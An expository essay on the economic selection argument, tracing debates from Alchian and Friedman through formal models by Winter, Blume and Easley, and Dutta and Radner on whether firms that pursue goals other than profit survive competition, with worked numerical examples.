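# Does competition eliminate firms that do not maximize profit?

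## What the selection argument claims

In economics, the selection argument is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so that the survivors act as if they did. Maximizing profit means choosing the actions with the highest expected profit over time, with later profits counted for slightly less than earlier ones. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman put the argument forward between 1950 and 1953. Managers may care about craftsmanship, the town or a quiet life, but on this view competition still removes their firms if they do not maximize profit. If the claim is right, a charity hospital should have trouble surviving alongside a commercial one, and so should an AI developer that commits itself to a mission while its rivals do not.

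A firm's freedom to pursue goals other than profit depends partly on its legal form, which determines who controls the firm and where its surplus goes.

| Legal form | Who controls it | Where the surplus goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, through the directors they elect | To shareholders, or back into the business |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders elect the directors, who must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit | As in an ordinary company |
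| Nonprofit | A board whose members own no share of it | Back into its work, never to the people who control it |
| Mutual, such as a building society or mutual insurer | Its customers, who own it | To customers, or into reserves |
| Worker cooperative | The people who work in it, who also own it | To those workers, or back into the business |

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, even a large one, but the law forbids paying it out to those in control. Economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint. Any of these firms may also have a mission constraint, a rule or commitment that makes it give up some profit for another goal.

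### Three versions

The argument came out of a dispute about pricing. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full cost, rather than by weighing the cost of one more unit against the income from it, as textbooks said. After the war Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup argued over whether managers really reasoned the textbook way. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces Alchian's impatience with both sides to his work at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. He found there that the standard forecasts of labour costs for a run of a thousand aircraft were off by 25 percent on average. If forecasts were that poor, the question of whether managers had calculated the best course was irrelevant.

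Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) argued that "maximize profit" is useless as an instruction because each action open to a firm has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but a real chance of ruin, while another has a lower average and hardly any risk. A manager can prefer one of them, but nobody can say in advance which will earn more, and choosing the higher average, which is what maximizing expected profit means, ignores the risk. Alchian therefore set aside firms' intentions and looked at what happens to them. Firms survive if they make money and disappear if they lose it. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. A firm's success depends on how it compares with its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if the whole field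 loafs.

That is a weak requirement. An industry of wasteful firms could go on being wasteful for a long time.

Enke's 1951 version, quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), depends on how intense competition is. He argued that where firms compete actively and are not isolated monopolies, the only survivors in the long run will be those that have come close to the best possible position, by luck or skill, and so earn the normal profits they need. Normal profit is just enough to keep capital in the business, and anything above it is economic rent.

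A hypothetical case shows why competition matters. Suppose the best bakery in a town can produce a loaf for $2.00, counting normal profit as a cost, and a second bakery spends 30 cents more because it buys only from local farms. At a price of $2.60 both do well, and the second covers its extra cost out of rent. Those margins draw in new bakeries and the price falls. Below $2.30 the second bakery can no longer cover its costs, and at $2.00 only a bakery that maximizes profit survives, so "positive profit" and "maximum profit" have become the same requirement. Alchian granted that the two coincide under perfect competition, but he called the assumption of perfect competition very implausible. He and Enke differ over how often competition pushes price down to the lowest possible cost, which can't be settled without evidence.

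Friedman went furthest, and for a different purpose. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), reprinted in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007), argues that economists should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Leaves sit on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, but they seek nothing; more of them grow where the sun is. An expert billiard player shoots as if he had solved the equations, and he would not be an expert unless he could reach the same result some other way. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. The real cause of a firm's conduct could be habit or pure chance. If the conduct happens to fit maximization, the firm prospers and gains resources to expand. If not, it loses resources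 and survives only as long as outsiders supply more. He concluded that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis".

The billiard analogy is weaker than it looks. Expert players shoot well by definition, because they are judged by their results, but a mediocre firm can survive if its rivals are also mediocre. The exception for outside resources is also large, because it covers any firm backed by a donor, a government or a patient owner. Friedman relied less on selection than on economists' long record of using the hypothesis without its predictions failing, though he admitted that this record is very hard to document.

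Alchian later moved toward Friedman's view. In 1950 he warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the best action "may be pushing his luck too far". But in a 1996 memoir, which opens *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), he wrote that competitive trial and error evolves toward the fittest, "whom economists characterize as profit maximizers". Levallois reads even the 1950 article as ending with an industry of maximizing firms, which is hard to reconcile with Alchian's warning.

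### Luck and the road out of Chicago

To show how much selection can do without reasoning, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving without knowing anything about the drivers. People will call the drivers on that road wise and foresighted. If the petrol stations move to another road, some stranded drivers set off again and the pattern of traffic changes, although no driver has changed course.

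He used the same reasoning against surveys of managers. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs, and more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour even though everyone answered truthfully.

Selection can favour profit maximizers only if some firms maximize profit, as Blume and Easley point out. Alchian distinguished the probability that a way of doing business appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared, and he saw no reason to assume that the most viable ways are also the most likely to appear.

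Alchian's other example illustrates how a firm could last a hundred years by luck, although people tend to take such age as proof that it does something right. He borrowed a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day. A pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if players passed the game to their heirs.

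With a fair coin, the chance that the first winner's lead never vanishes in N tosses is roughly √(2/(πN)). Ten years of play is about 105 million tosses, so the chance is about 0.00008, and about 78 of the million pairs would remain. Alchian's figures are a little high but of the right order of magnitude. Most pairs drop out almost at once, but because the chance falls only with the square root of time, a game a hundred times longer would still leave a tenth as many pairs.

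A century-old firm may therefore be well run, or it may be a lucky survivor among many firms. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many firms started and how much risk each one took. The survival of one old firm, whether a cooperative or a profit-seeking company, is therefore poor evidence that its way of doing business works.

### How the removal would happen

Alchian, Enke and Friedman left the mechanism of selection mostly implicit. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) separates two mechanisms that economists often treat as one, the first working through a firm's own money and the second through outside investors' money. Takeover and imitation are also selection mechanisms.

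The simplest way competition eliminates firms is through losses. A firm that keeps losing money uses up its capital and has to close. This only eliminates firms that fail to break even, so a firm can survive it while making a modest profit and giving up the rest of its potential profit to pursue other goals.

Selection through growth is slower, but it also affects firms that never lose money. Suppose two firms start at equal size and grow out of retained earnings, the profits a firm reinvests instead of paying out. If one grows at 8 percent a year and the other at 5 percent, the slower firm has about 30 percent of their combined capital after thirty years and about 6 percent after a hundred. By then it is many times larger than when it began, but it is a minor firm in the industry. Selection through growth does not automatically favour profit-seekers, though. Growth depends on the share of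 profit a firm keeps as well as on the profit itself, and a nonprofit, which has no owners to pay, can keep all of it.

Investors can also refuse to fund a firm that needs outside money to build or expand. They have other uses for their money, and the selection argument says that profit attracts them. This pressure depends on how well investors judge firms, and it doesn't affect a firm that never needs their money. Firms can also face takeover, in which an outsider who thinks a company could earn more buys its shares, replaces the managers and keeps the gain. A nonprofit can't be taken over this way because it has no shares for an outsider to buy, and a mutual or worker cooperative normally has none either unless it first changes its legal form.

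Imitation changes how firms behave without eliminating any of them. Alchian wrote that managers facing uncertainty copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, such as customary markups or "proper" advertising budgets. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. Managers also proceed by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this leads to the best position. He compared the manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of the rock it is on but might first have to go down to reach the top of the mound.

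### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the whole approach in 1952. She wrote that biological analogies suggest explanations that "do not depend upon the conscious willed decisions of human beings" (quoted in Liberty Matters' *The Centrality of Human Purposiveness*, 2017). Unlike plants, which cannot decide to move into the sun, people who run firms can decide to move, and they look for profit on purpose. They can also change what other firms must do to survive, because an entrepreneur who meets a want that nobody had served shifts prices.

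Penrose also had a political worry. She wrote that attributing the growth of firms to laws of nature surrounds it with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She had in mind social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary ideas to defend the existing order. Most later readers passed over this side of her article, which Levallois recovers in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*

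Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He said that an earlier draft had contained no biology and that readers had urged him to add it as an aid. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's own article, which said that the approach embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection.

Alchian has the better case on the narrow point. His example of the travellers does not depend on biology, and his discussion of imitation had already allowed for purposeful behaviour. But his reply does not answer Penrose's stronger point, as his own example shows. The economist can predict the traffic because she knows where the petrol is. If some of the travellers can build petrol stations, she has to know what they intend before she can predict anything. Alchian also never said what plays the part of genes, a related gap that Levallois notes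 and that critics from Penrose onward have pressed. Selection can sort firms by type only if each firm stays the same type for long enough. A firm that can change its aims partway through may avoid elimination by becoming a different type.

### Closure, change and survival

Asking only whether a firm "survives" is therefore too coarse. A firm under pressure from more profitable rivals may close. It may instead keep trading but give up what made it different, either by formally converting to another legal form (demutualization, in the case of a mutual) or by quietly changing its behavior under the old charter. Or it may survive with its goals intact, because it earns rents that can pay for them, because an outsider covers the cost, or because customers value the goals enough to pay for them.

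Closure and change are easy to confuse in the data. If the number of mutual insurers in a country falls, some may have gone bankrupt, while others may have become ordinary companies with the same staff and policyholders. The number of nonprofit hospitals can also stay steady while the hospitals come to behave like their commercial neighbours. Strictly, the selection argument predicts that firms that keep pursuing goals other than maximum profit will close or lose market share. Imitation and pressure from investors more naturally lead firms to change.

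Which outcome matters depends on who is asking. In the bakery example, the second bakery could close. It could stop buying from local farms and match the going price, in which case the bakers would keep their jobs but the farms would lose their buyer, as they would if it closed. Or it could keep buying locally and hold a small share of the trade for decades by selling to the few people who will pay $2.30.

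## Models in which firms grow out of their own profits

The selection argument is easiest to defend when firms' only source of money is their own sales. A firm that earns more can then buy more machines and materials the next year, and no donor or investor can rescue one that earns less. *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964) put this idea into a formal model. Sidney Winter began the work in 1959 as a dissertation, to find out whether Friedman's conclusion followed from natural selection among firms. He returned to the question in 1971, and again in 1982 in a book with Richard Nelson, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*.

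In Winter's model, each firm follows its own rule for how much to produce and what to charge. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow, firms that make a loss shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The more profitable rules therefore account for a growing share of the industry's output, even if no firm changes its rule.

How fast this happens depends on the gap in profit rates. Suppose two firms start at equal size and reinvest everything they earn, one earning 10 percent a year and the other 8 percent. After t years the ratio of their sizes is (1.10/1.08)^t. The more profitable firm has about 55 percent of their combined size after ten years, and it takes about 38 years to become twice as large as the other. If the returns are 20 and 10 percent, it takes about 8 years.

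| Yearly returns of the two firms | Share of the more profitable firm after 10 years | Years until it is twice as large | Years until it has 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 9% | 52% | 76 | 241 |
| 10% and 8% | 55% | 38 | 120 |
| 10% and 5% | 61% | 15 | 47 |
| 20% and 10% | 70% | 8 | 25 |

Selection through growth is very slow when firms' returns differ only slightly. A firm that gives up one percentage point of return to pursue another goal would take three generations to fall to half its rival's size, but one that gives up half its return is in trouble within a decade or two.

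### What has to stay the same

The more profitable firm has to keep its advantage for all those years. Nelson and Winter's version, as Blume and Easley describe it in their 2007 survey, assumes that prices stay fixed whatever the firms do and that every firm has access to the same technology. One way of running a firm is then always the best, and firms that use it outgrow the rest. At least one firm also has to be using it from the start.

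For selection to work, firms also have to keep their habits. Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* traces this condition to Penrose, whose criticism of Alchian heavily influenced Winter's model. Winter therefore separated a firm's "rule of action", which has to persist, from the actions it takes. A firm that always adds 20 percent to its average cost will change its price whenever its costs change, but its pricing rule stays the same.

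The separation also revealed a problem for Friedman's argument. Profits depend on what a firm does, and two different rules can lead to the same action. Imagine two laundries that each employ one worker per machine. One owner has worked out that this is the cheapest arrangement at current wages, while the other has always done it that way. The laundries have the same costs and profits, so competition doesn't favor either one. Winter's model reaches equilibrium when every remaining firm breaks even and none grows or shrinks, and firms with non-maximizing rules can then survive indefinitely alongside the maximizers.

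Friedman could reply that this is all he needs, since both laundries behave as if they maximized profit. But economists mostly use the assumption to predict what firms will do when something changes. If wages double, the calculating owner buys more machines and the habitual one doesn't, so the prediction fails for half the market. Selection then starts again, and it removes the habitual laundry only if the new wages last long enough. Winter thought it quite uncertain that real conditions would change enough and then stay the same for long enough.

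He found two other weak points. First, if enough new firms of an unprofitable type keep entering an industry, that type can dominate it even though it is worse at surviving. Second, when firms that hit on a profitable action expand, they bid up the price of what they buy, and they may no longer be the most profitable firms at the new prices.

Later simulations give Winter some support. Tokumaru reports one by Ulrich Witt from 1986 in which the profit maximizers were the most profitable firms but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules of thumb. The maximizers had built almost exactly the capacity they needed, so they had no slack when demand shifted unexpectedly. In a 2002 simulation by Lee and Deguchi, firms pursued profit, market share or technical progress, and none of the three types took over the industry. Results like these depend on how the modeller sets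 up the shocks, so they show that maximizers can lose in a coherent model, but not how often they do.

In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) looked back on his dissertation and wrote that Friedman's conclusion had turned out to be sensitive to several assumptions Friedman never mentioned. He wanted a theory economists could use to determine when profit maximization is a reasonable assumption.

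### Patient owners

Blume and Easley carried out the most careful test of the growth argument in 2002, using a model in which prices move and firms differ in technology. Each capitalist owns one firm. Production takes a period and firms cannot borrow, so a firm must pay for its inputs with its own money before it has anything to sell. When the revenue comes in, the owner decides how much to spend on himself and how much to reinvest. A firm's growth therefore depends on both its return and its owner's patience.

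Economists measure that willingness with a discount factor, the weight below 1 that a person puts on enjoyment one period from now compared with enjoyment today. An owner with a discount factor of 0.99 hardly minds waiting a year, and one with 0.96 minds somewhat more.

In Blume and Easley's main theorem, survival depends on βR, the discount factor β multiplied by the marginal return R, which is what the last dollar put into the firm brings back, including that dollar. Suppose we compare two owners, Hana and Karl, by dividing Karl's βR by Hana's in each period and multiplying these ratios together over time. If the product shrinks toward zero, so do Karl's share of all the capital in the economy and his consumption.

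The proof starts from the rule that an owner who saves sensibly leaves money in the firm until a dollar spent today is worth as much to him as that dollar invested, grown by R, and discounted by β. It follows that if Hana's βR is always higher than Karl's by some margin, the value Karl places on one more dollar of spending rises without limit relative to the value Hana places on one. Hana's value can't fall toward zero, because there is only so much in the economy for her to consume. Karl's value must therefore rise without limit, which means that his consumption falls toward zero even though he makes the best choice for himself at every step.

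Suppose Hana's firm earns 8 percent a year and her discount factor β is 0.99, while Karl's firm earns 10 percent and his β is 0.96. Multiplying β by one plus the return gives 0.99 × 1.08 = 1.0692 for Hana and 0.96 × 1.10 = 1.056 for Karl. In the simplest case, where owners have logarithmic utility (each further 1 percent of spending is worth the same to them, however rich they are), an owner leaves exactly the fraction β of revenue in the firm. If both start with $100, Hana has $108 after a year, spends $1.08 and keeps $106.92 in the business. Karl has $110, spends $4.40 and keeps $105.60. If the returns never change, Hana's less profitable firm is twice the size of Karl's after about 56 years. Her firm would grow as fast as his even if it earned only 6.7 percent.

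If all owners are equally patient, the first half of the selection argument holds in this model. A firm that fails to maximize will lose out to a maximizer with the same technology, provided it keeps doing worse by at least some fixed margin. These lapses can be rare as long as they never stop, but a firm that lapses a few times and then always maximizes can survive. The two firms need not be in the same industry, because only their rates of return matter. If owners differ in patience, a firm that gives up profit may survive instead of a maximizer because its owner is more patient. Between two maximizers with similar long-run returns, the one with the more patient owner survives.

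Another exception, unrelated to patience, arises when each firm is the only producer of a good that people want. Neither firm can then vanish, however badly it is run, because as its output shrank, the price of its product would rise until the firm became profitable again.

Because the model has a fixed supply of inputs, a firm whose share goes to zero also shrinks to nothing, which need not happen in a growing industry. The model has no nonprofits, only owners who want to consume. But a rule against paying out profit affects growth much as an extremely patient owner would, so the theorem gives some reason to doubt that a nonprofit with a modest surplus must lose ground to a company that earns more and pays much of it out.

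Patience also makes it harder to say what "maximizing" means. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, extended Winter's critique of Friedman by asking what it would mean for behaviour to be rational or maximizing in an evolutionary setting, and argued that the answer is neither obvious nor straightforward. Karl runs his firm for the highest return and takes out as much as suits him, so he is a maximizer by the usual definition. But selection favours Hana's firm, and an observer a century later would find it dominant and might well conclude that it must have been the better maximizer.

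### When growth moves prices

Even if only profit maximizers survive, the economy may not look like the textbook economy of profit maximizers. Tjalling Koopmans raised this objection in 1957. Economists were defending the assumption of profit maximization by arguing that firms are penalized for departing from it. If that was their reason for believing it, he wrote in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, "we should postulate that basis itself". In other words, economists should model the process that penalizes firms, because it might lead to a different outcome. Nelson and Winter partly conceded the point in their book. They noted that the ranking of rules by profitability might change with market conditions, but they did not work out what would happen if it did.

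Blume and Easley give an example in which every firm maximizes profit. The economy has two goods, which we can think of as bolts and nuts. A bolt-maker produces one bolt and a tenth of a nut from each unit of input, while a nut-maker produces one nut and almost no bolts. Only one division of inputs between the two kinds of firm is efficient, and if the economy reaches that division, it stays there.

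The economy may never reach the efficient allocation, though. If the bolt-maker has slightly too much capital, it makes too many bolts, and since people need nuts to go with them, the price of bolts collapses. The bolt-maker takes a large loss and the nut-maker a large gain, so next period there are too many nuts. In one version of the example, the efficient share for the bolt-maker is 53 percent of the inputs. If it starts with 50 percent, Blume and Easley's equations imply shares of 61, 39, 84, 36 and 88 percent in the next five periods. The swings keep growing, and in every period a different mix of bolts and nuts would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

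The swings become permanent only when prices are very sensitive, so that a 10 percent change in the relative price of the two goods shifts the proportions people buy by less than about 4 percent. Goods that people use together in nearly fixed amounts can meet this condition. Firms in direct competition usually sell close substitutes, and for substitutes the model settles at the efficient division. The cycles are therefore a better argument against Friedman's picture of the economy as a whole than against the claim that a firm will lose out to a more profitable rival selling the same thing.

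In a second, more damaging example, Blume and Easley added two firms that waste inputs: the bolt-maker and the nut-maker together could use the same materials to make more of whatever either new firm makes. (In this version the nut-maker makes a few more bolts than before.) When buyers are very rigid about the proportions of nuts and bolts they want, the two efficient firms disappear and only the wasteful ones are left. The likely reason is that the wasteful firms are less specialized, so price swings hurt them less. At one such setting the nut-maker would lose about 70 percent of its capital in one period and gain about 80 percent in the next, leaving it with little more than half of what it had.

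This doesn't contradict their theorem, which is about one firm doing consistently better than another. Here neither efficient firm does consistently better than the wasteful ones, although the two together would if someone could shift capital between them at the right times. Blume and Easley point out that if the two merged, the wasteful firms would vanish. They also simulate an economy of only wasteful firms in which an entrepreneur discovers the bolt-maker's method, which any efficient economy would use. The entrepreneur loses everything, even after starting with a third of all the capital. Outside investors with perfect foresight would solve the problem by moving their money in time, but Blume and Easley find that less well-informed investors can keep bad firms going.

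Harsher competition does not cure this kind of instability. In *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?*, Saint-Paul studied a model in which firms differ, as in Nelson and Winter's, in how much labour they use for each unit of capital, and the more successful types multiply faster. Stronger selection brings the mix of firms closer to the best one for current conditions, but it can also amplify the swings in prices, because firms multiply in response to prices that are wrong. It also leaves fewer firms of the types that are doing badly now, so if conditions change to favour one of those types, it has few firms to grow from and the economy takes longer to adjust.

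## Models with risk, outside investors and few competitors

Blume and Easley's 2002 model leaves out chance. When profits depend partly on chance, it is not obvious what maximizing profit means, as Alchian complained in 1950. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) defined the phrase precisely and proved that firms that maximize profit in this sense are certain to fail.

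They defined profit as the expected amount of money that owners take out of the firm, with later payments discounted at the market rate of interest. If they had counted earnings instead, an owner who maximized expected profit would never pay anything out, because money left in the firm postpones ruin, which ends all earnings. Investors would then never get a return.

### Why maximizing payouts ends in ruin

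In the simplest version of the model, a firm starts with some capital and its earnings vary randomly around a fixed average. The owner can withdraw money at any time but can't put it back. If the firm's capital reaches zero, it closes for good.

The owner only has to decide when to take money out. When the firm is close to ruin, a dollar left in it may absorb a loss that would otherwise end the firm and all its future profits, so that dollar is worth more than a dollar to the owner. Each additional dollar of capital helps less, until at some level a dollar in the firm is worth as much as a dollar in the owner's pocket. Dutta and Radner prove that the best policy is to withdraw nothing while capital is below this level, which they call the barrier, and to withdraw any excess above it.

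The firm's capital can then never rise above the barrier. Each time capital reaches the barrier, there is some chance that a run of losses will reduce it to zero before it gets back. The firm faces that chance over and over, so it eventually fails. This is still true if the owner can choose between safer and riskier lines of business, provided that none is entirely safe and that extra capital brings diminishing returns. Such an owner chooses safer lines when the firm is nearly broke, and the line with the highest average earnings, whatever its risk, when capital is at the barrier.

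A firm can last forever if it pays out a fixed amount each year that is less than its average earnings. Its chance of ever being ruined is exp(−2(m − w)y/s), where m is its average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is its starting capital and s is the variance of its yearly earnings. Suppose a firm starts with $5 million and earns $1 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $2 million (so s = 4, with money in millions). It loses money in about three years out of ten. If it never pays out anything, its chance of ruin is exp(−2.5), or about 8 percent. The chance rises to exp(−1.25), or about 29 percent, if it pays out half its average earnings, and to 100 percent if it follows the profit-maximizing rule.

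Ruin is certain, but it can take a long time. Dutta and Radner's formulas give a barrier of $8.4 million for this firm at a 5 percent interest rate, and the firm then lasts 116 years on average. At 10 percent, the owner wants to take money out sooner, so the barrier is only $5.7 million and the average life is 27 years. The chance of ruin at 5 percent interest rises over time as follows.

| What the firm pays out | Ruined within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
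|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Half its average earnings, every year | 20% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| Everything above $8.4 million (the profit-maximizing rule) | 10% | 24% | 58% | 100% |

For about the first 35 years, the profit maximizer is less likely to have failed than the firm that pays out half its average earnings, because the profit maximizer pays out nothing until it has built up its capital.

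Safety also costs investors little in this model. If the owner raised the barrier from $8.4 million to $12 million, the firm would be worth about 9 percent less to its investors but would last more than 700 years on average. So a firm can greatly outlive the profit maximizers while staying close to maximum profit, and Friedman could fairly say that such a firm approximately maximizes profit.

Actuaries had been working on the same problem, which they call de Finetti's dividend problem, with an insurance company in place of the firm. Gerber and Shiu (2004), in *Optimal Dividends*, used the same kind of random earnings and derived an expression that determines how long a company with a barrier is likely to last. *Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem* (2018) repeats that ruin is certain under the best barrier rule and gives this as a reason to add a limit on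 the timing of ruin. In *Optimization of dividend and reinsurance strategies under ruin probability constraint* (2010), the company's chance of ruin within a set number of years cannot exceed a cap. If the barrier that would otherwise be best is too risky, the company does best to choose the higher barrier at which the chance equals the cap, and shareholders get less.

### Whether investors would pay for safety

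If investors funded only profit maximizers, the certain ruin of those firms would not weaken the selection argument much, since no other firms would exist to outlive them. Dutta and Radner therefore added a capital market, in which founders compete for money and investors care only about the return on their investment.

Suppose investors can get $1.10 of value for each dollar they invest elsewhere, and a firm with an unusually good product could give them $1.30. Its founder only has to offer them $1.10 and can do what he likes with the other 20 cents, which are economic rent. In Dutta and Radner's example, the founder runs the firm as a profit maximizer would but leaves his own share of the payouts inside it. When an identical profit-maximizing firm fails, his firm still has that money. From then on it pays out less than its average earnings, which gives it a chance of lasting forever. Its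 investors receive the going return throughout.

If new firms of both kinds arrive every year, the profit maximizers' share of all surviving firms eventually falls toward zero. The number of maximizers levels off, because old ones fail about as fast as new ones arrive, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing. This can take a very long time. If ten maximizers arrive each year and last 116 years on average, their number levels off at about 1,160. If one firm that will never fail arrives each year, such firms need more than a thousand years to outnumber the maximizers. If the maximizers last 27 years on average, it takes 270 years.

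This argument depends on rents, which exist only if nobody can copy the best firms instantly. Dutta and Radner concede that if anyone could instantly start any number of firms as good as the best one, investors would fund only profit maximizers. Any delay in copying, however short, restores some rents.

They also discuss takeovers, which the model leaves out. A firm that accumulates cash is an obvious target for an outsider who would pay the cash out. How much cash managers can keep therefore depends on the cost of a takeover, which includes the loss of what the present managers know. If takeovers are very expensive, they don't happen. At a moderate cost, the threat of one limits the cash reserve without eliminating it.

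Investors might also rescue a firm that runs out of money. If new money always cost the same and the firm was worth saving the first time, a profit maximizer could survive by returning to its investors repeatedly. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue is likely to cost more than the last, until closing the firm is cheaper. That is plausible for a firm with a history of failures, but it is an assumption, and their result would not hold while rescues stayed cheap.

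Firms that survive forever in this model do so by accumulating savings. Spending on a mission takes money out of a firm just as a dividend does, so a nonprofit that spends half its average surplus on free care has the same 29 percent chance of ruin as a company with the same starting capital and earnings that pays that sum to shareholders. A nonprofit that spent everything above a fixed reserve would be certain to fail eventually. A rule against paying owners therefore helps a firm survive only to the extent that the firm saves the money.

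### Backers with mistaken beliefs

Dutta and Radner's investors all judge firms correctly. Blume and Easley also asked what happens when investors judge them incorrectly. In the part of their 2002 paper on capital markets, capitalists can lend to one another and invest their savings in any firm. If they all forecast prices and returns correctly, they fund only the firms with the highest return, and a wasteful firm never opens when another firm with the same technology maximizes profit. Blume and Easley call this poor support for the selection argument, since investors have sorted the firms before any of them open and no selection takes place.

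A wasteful firm can open only if some investors expect too much of it, and it then lasts as long as they have money to put in. Its survival therefore depends on whether people with mistaken beliefs lose their money to people with accurate ones.

Markets are complete when people can trade claims to a payment in every possible future circumstance. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that who survives in such an economy depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient people, the market favors those with accurate beliefs. People sell claims on futures they consider unlikely in order to buy claims on futures they consider likely, so those with the right probabilities end up holding claims on what actually happens.

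How fast this works depends on the size of the mistake. Suppose that one of two events occurs in each round, the first with a probability of 60 percent, and that investors divide their wealth between claims on the two events in proportion to their beliefs. If two investors start equally rich, one who knows the true probability will typically be about seven times as rich after 100 rounds as one who thinks it is 50 percent. If the other investor thinks it is 59 percent, becoming twice as rich as him takes about 3,300 rounds. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove that however small the error, an investor who considers only wrong models of the market will almost surely lose his whole share of the wealth to a rival whose method adapts to results without assuming any model. But this result is about the very long run, and a firm whose backers are slightly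 too hopeful could survive for centuries.

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a claim that pays out if a particular hospital is badly managed in 2040. Blume and Easley describe how well-informed investors can lose wealth relative to others in such a market. People who are too optimistic about an asset push up its price. Others who see that it is overpriced may reasonably decide to spend more now and invest less. Their savings then shrink, and the optimists end up with most of the wealth.

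Another example uses the economy of bolts and nuts, in which the efficient division puts 53 percent of the money into the bolt-maker. Blume and Easley add a wasteful nut-maker, which produces only 80 percent as much as the efficient one from the same inputs. One investor always expects the prices that would hold if everybody judged correctly. The other always puts 87.5 percent of his money into the bolt-maker and the rest into the wasteful nut-maker. The second investor and the wasteful firm both survive unless the first investor starts with more than 99.94 percent of all the wealth.

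The first investor expects prices that would be right only if he held all the wealth. When he holds slightly less, his rule puts too little money into bolts. Bolts become scarce, the bolt-maker's return rises, and the foolish investor, who holds mostly bolts, gains more than he wastes. The first investor's share of the wealth eventually fluctuates between about 38 and 71 percent.

Blume and Easley chose the first investor's rule to make this happen, and they note that other rules of the same form lead to the efficient result. The example therefore proves only that misguided backers can survive. An investor who forecast correctly in all circumstances, including every other investor's mistakes, would take over in their examples, but they doubt that such an investor exists.

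### Hurting a rival more than oneself

The firms discussed so far have been too small to affect prices. When an industry has only a few firms, each one's output affects the price the others get, so a firm can lower its rivals' profits by changing its output. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm that does not maximize profit can therefore be more likely to survive than rivals that do, because it may lower their chances of survival even more than its own.

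Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price equal to 150 minus their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If each produces 40 units, the price is 70 and each makes a profit of 1,600. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so both are maximizing profit. If firm A raises its output to 50, the price falls to 60.

| Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
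|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 50 | 40 | 600 | 500 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | −700 | −600 |

A's profit falls by 100 and B's by 400. Both get 10 less for each of the 40 units they were already selling, but A also earns 300 on its 10 extra units. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006) explain in *Economic Darwinism* why this advantage lasts as long as the price is above the cost of another unit. In this example, A's lead over B equals the difference in their outputs multiplied by the gap between price and unit cost. The larger producer is therefore ahead when the price is above 30 and behind when it is below 30.

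In the same example, A falls behind its rival if it produces less. Suppose it cuts its output from 40 to 30, perhaps because its owners want to be more careful about how they make the product. The price rises to 80, and A earns 1,500, the same as when it expanded to 50, but B now earns 2,000. A loses 100 in either case, but it ends up 300 ahead of B if it expands and 500 behind if it cuts. In an industry with few firms, a mission that makes a firm produce less therefore puts it at a greater disadvantage than the fall in its own profit would suggest. The same problem arises in races between AI developers.

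This matters only if a firm's survival depends on how its profit compares with its rivals'. It may, if investors move their money to whichever firm did better, or if boards fire the manager with the worse results. But if a firm needs only enough profit to stay in business, 1,500 may be as good as 1,600, and B's profit of 2,000 does not harm A until B uses it, for example to build a larger plant or cut its price.

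### Copying the winner

Firms may also compare profits to decide whom to copy. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied an industry in which a fixed number of firms choose how much to produce. They tend to copy outputs that have been successful and occasionally try something else. If these experiments are rare, in the long run the industry is nearly always at the competitive output, the amount that would maximize each firm's profit if it took the price as given. Here, that means each firm produces 60 units at a price of 30 and earns no profit beyond the normal return included in costs.

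The table shows one route to this result. A tries 50 and earns more than B, so B copies it. Then one of them tries 60, and the other copies that too. A single jump to 60 would also work from any other starting point, because the firm that jumps always earns more than the one that doesn't. Once both are at 60, a firm that tries any other amount earns less than its rival and goes back. By always copying the more profitable firm, the two have reduced their combined profit from 3,200 to zero.

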